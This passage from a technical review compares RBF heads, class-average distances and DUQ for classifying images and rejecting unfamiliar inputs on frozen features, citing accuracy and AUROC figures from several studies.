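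Udayangani and colleagues also found that training the kernel widths lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.820 to 0.815. Halving the fixed widths raised the AUROC to 0.823 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Using narrower kernels only for older classes raised the AUROC to 0.839. Their best version also multiplied the confidence by the input's similarity to the nearest of the vectors learned for each group of classes, and reached 0.844. As in the multi-layer RBF network, minimizing a loss on familiar examples was a poor way to choose the kernel widths.

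### When a trained layer may be worth it

Class averages can classify poorly even when the features are strong. Tao, Won and Choi (2026), in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, tested this with DINOv2 features of household objects. Averages of cut-out training images identified only 39.9% of objects photographed against real backgrounds, 43 percentage points less than with the backgrounds removed. A trained head with fixed prototypes reached 45.9%. Its prototypes came from 3D scans, but random ones did nearly as well in a system that combined the head with the class averages. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, came within half a point of the combined system on one of three datasets and beat it on the other two.

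These tests did not include rejection, but they suggest using a linear classifier to name the class and distances only to reject inputs. They also suggest that a distance rule may reject a familiar object if a new background moves it far from its class average.

Training the extractor together with a distance layer can reduce accuracy far more. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) trained DUQ successfully on CIFAR-100, reaching 57.9% accuracy. But on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, DUQ reached 6.7%, compared with 58.3% for an ordinary softmax network.

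A trained RBF head on frozen features avoids most of this loss. It makes most sense when a linear classifier is not accurate enough and the head needs several layers, since adding layers did not make it worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. It may also help when there are too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix, which has about 295,000 distinct entries for 768 features. But the plain distance to class averages doesn't need a covariance matrix either, and it did better than the RBF head in most of Khanna and colleagues' tests. Class averages take little compute, so it makes sense to try them first and use an RBF head only if it does better on held-out data.
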